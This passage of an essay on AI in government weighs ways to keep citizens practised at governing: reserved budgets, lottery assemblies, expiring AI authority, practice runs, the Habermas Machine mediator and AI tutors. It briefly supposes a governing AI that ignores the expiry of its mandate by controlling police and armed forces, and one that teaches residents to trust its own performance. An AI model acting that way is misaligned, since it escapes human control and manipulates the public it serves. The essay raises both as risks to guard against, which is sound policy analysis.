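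People disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knows of. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Amodei in turn accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

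In the remarks that Mills and Castro report, Amodei, Altman and Wang rely on self-determination, legitimacy and safety. None of them mentions what governing does for the people who govern, or asks whether people who had stopped governing could start again. This may be because the educative argument is awkward for anyone selling AI, since a company that thought people needed practice in making decisions would have to ask how its own products affect that practice.

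### Public opinion and an AI minister

Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. This is one writer's impression, which no survey has confirmed. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public.

That may be compatible with the 2021 survey Lechterman cites, even though many people in it supported replacing some politicians with AI. Someone fed up with politicians could want to give a few of their seats to a machine and still refuse to give it final authority over everything. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release in 2022, so the answers may be a poor guide to what people would say now.

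In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the job of keeping corruption out of public contracts. Diella had started as an assistant that helped people get official documents online. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so voters who disliked its work could still blame a human and remove him. Despite its title, Diella was meant to administer under human rules, which is far from handing government over to AI. The plan also threatened very little civic education, since ordinary Albanians had never awarded these contracts and officials did not learn public spirit by rigging them.

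### Ways to keep people in practice

A country that uses AI in government could still try to keep its citizens capable of governing. The proposals below differ in whether people's decisions have real effects, how many people get practice, and how much worse the decisions would be than if AI made them.

| Proposal | Are the stakes real? | Who gets practice? | Cost in worse decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
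| Decisions reserved for people | Yes | Those who volunteer or whom a lottery picks | Rises as the AI improves |
| Assemblies with binding power | Yes | Potentially every adult, about once | Depends on the questions they get |
| AI authority that expires unless renewed | Only if people could manage without the AI | Everyone votes, but few govern | None until people refuse to renew |
| Practice runs without AI | Yes, if some of the decisions count | Mostly officials | Small, and easy to adjust |
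| AI mediators | Only if the group has power | Potentially everyone | Probably little |
| AI civic tutors | No | Potentially everyone | None |

The simplest of these is to reserve some decisions for citizens. Suppose the earlier town of 16,000 adults, with a budget of £40 million, sets aside 1 per cent, or £400,000, for 500 residents to spend each year. If the AI would do 10 per cent more good with that money, reserving it costs the town £40,000 a year, or £80 for each resident who takes part. That is well below the £600 that each resident's learning was assumed to be worth. If the AI would do twice as much good, the cost rises to £800 each, which is more than the learning is worth. If a lottery picked nobody twice until everyone had served, it would take 32 years to reach every adult, so most people would serve about twice in their lives.

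Residents who control a small share of the budget may learn less than residents who divide all of it, and the villagers in Sierra Leone show that controlling money doesn't guarantee measurable learning. The residents could also ask an AI how to spend the £400,000 and follow its plan. The town can't realistically stop them, but it could ask each resident to write down a plan, with reasons, before the group looks at the AI's.

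### Assemblies that can decide

Assemblies picked by lottery could reach many more people than juries do now. In a country of 50 million adults, giving each adult one turn in 60 years of adult life would take about 833,000 places a year. That is roughly 8,300 assemblies of 100 people, or about 21 a year in each of 400 local districts. If every member received £100 a day for five days, pay would total about £417 million a year, or a little over £8 per adult.

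Suitable questions for the assemblies are probably harder to find than the money. Each district would need 21 matters a year that deserve five days of discussion and that an AI would not decide very much better. If officials kept the important matters for the AI, assembly members would notice that they were deciding only minor ones, such as the colour of bus shelters.

Binding power also raises a problem of consent, because a district of 125,000 adults would have to obey 100 people it did not choose. British Columbia avoided this by putting its assembly's proposal to a public vote, but this left the final decision to voters rather than the assembly. A district could instead let the assembly's decision stand unless enough residents petitioned for a vote. The members would then usually decide the matter, and they would have to consider what their neighbours would accept.

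If people could easily refuse to join an assembly, those who already liked politics would take most of the places, and those with the least practice would stay at home. Spain drafts its polling officers, and a country that took seriously the idea that taking part educates citizens might have to draft assembly members too.

### Authority that runs out

A legislature could give an AI authority over, say, taxes for five years, after which that authority would lapse unless people voted to renew it. Under the legal process that Bentham's Bulldog suggests, people would instead have to act to take power back. An expiry date helps if citizens have become passive, because the question of renewal comes up without anyone organising a campaign.

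The renewal vote would give people little practice, because it would come only once every five years and voting in mass elections seems to teach voters very little. Its value is mainly that it lets citizens take government back from the AI, and that depends on whether they could still manage without it. If nobody remembers how to set taxes, voters will renew the AI's authority however badly it has done. Under the earlier model of lost experience, a country that loses between 2 and 5 per cent of its capacity each year would still have 71 to 83 per cent of it at the first renewal, after five years. By the fourth, after twenty years, more than half would be gone, and people would be much less able to refuse renewal even though the voting procedure had not changed.

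One remedy would be to have people run each department for six months before its renewal vote. The department would probably run worse than usual during that time, but voters would see what refusing renewal would involve, and some officials would have done the work recently. The law would also have to keep the police and armed forces under human command, because an AI that controlled them could ignore the expiry date.

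### Practice runs

Officials could also keep in practice by deciding some cases without AI. Suppose a housing officer decides 200 applications a year by hand and gets 10 per cent wrong, while the AI would get 0.1 per cent wrong. If all her decisions take effect, about 20 applicants a year get a wrong answer, compared with almost none under the AI. Applicants would avoid that harm if none of her decisions took effect, but then she would only be doing an exercise.

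A lottery is a middle option. The officer decides all 200 cases, and the office then draws lots to choose which of her decisions will stand. If half of them stand, about 10 applicants get a wrong answer, and if one in ten stands, about 2 do. She has to take every case seriously because any of them might count. The office is honest with her that not all her decisions will count, and nobody corrects the ones that stand, which avoids the problem of the judge who quietly corrects the jury. Nobody knows how low the chance of a decision standing could go before officers stopped caring.

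The applicants could still reasonably complain that they were being used for training. A quick appeal would limit the harm to a few weeks' delay for most of them, and the officer would learn from it which cases she got wrong.

Practice runs would mostly train officials, so they fit the recovery argument better than the educative argument. A council could adapt the idea by holding every fourth meeting without AI and making the votes at that meeting binding. It could also publish how many of its decisions people still make. Mowshowitz mentions that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to get reports on how far AI companies have automated their own work, and citizens could use similar reports about their government.

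### AI as mediator

AI could also help people to deliberate with each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher whose ideal of rational discussion Elster examined. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statement that does best in this simulated vote. The members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

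In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided after using the machine. Such a machine could serve millions of people at once, which human mediators can't do.

The experiments measured agreement, which is not part of civic capacity. The Habermas Machine also does some of the work that was supposed to educate people. Elster's landowner had to defend his bypass to a public meeting as good for the town, and doing so might have led him to care about the town. With the machine, he could type his selfish reasons in private and let the software find wording that his neighbours would accept. He would still have to read the group's statement and respond to it, which is some practice, but he would no longer have to work out what might persuade the others.

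The tutoring studies suggest a way to keep more of the benefit. The group could write its own statement first and then compare it with the machine's. If the group could also decide something, such as whether to close a street to traffic, its members would have a reason to care about any difference between the two statements.

### AI as civic tutor

An AI tutor could explain a council's accounts to anyone who asked, at any hour, and it would not make the council's decisions worse because it would have no part in them. But it would be hard to get people to use it to learn, since voters have no exam to prepare for and many would just ask for the answer.

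Tutors would therefore probably work best alongside real responsibility. A resident who learns in February that she will join the planning assembly in March has a reason to find out what a drainage survey is. The tutor could give her last year's applications to decide, ask for her reasons before showing her what the council decided, and point out anything she missed. A district could test the tutor by giving it to a random half of its assembly members and comparing how well each half spots the flaws in a new application.

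Someone would also have to decide what the tutor teaches. If the AI that runs the town also explains the town's budget, residents may learn to accept its answers to every question, including whether it is doing a good job. A tutor from a different developer would be safer, as would one required to show residents the best case against the governing AI's plans.
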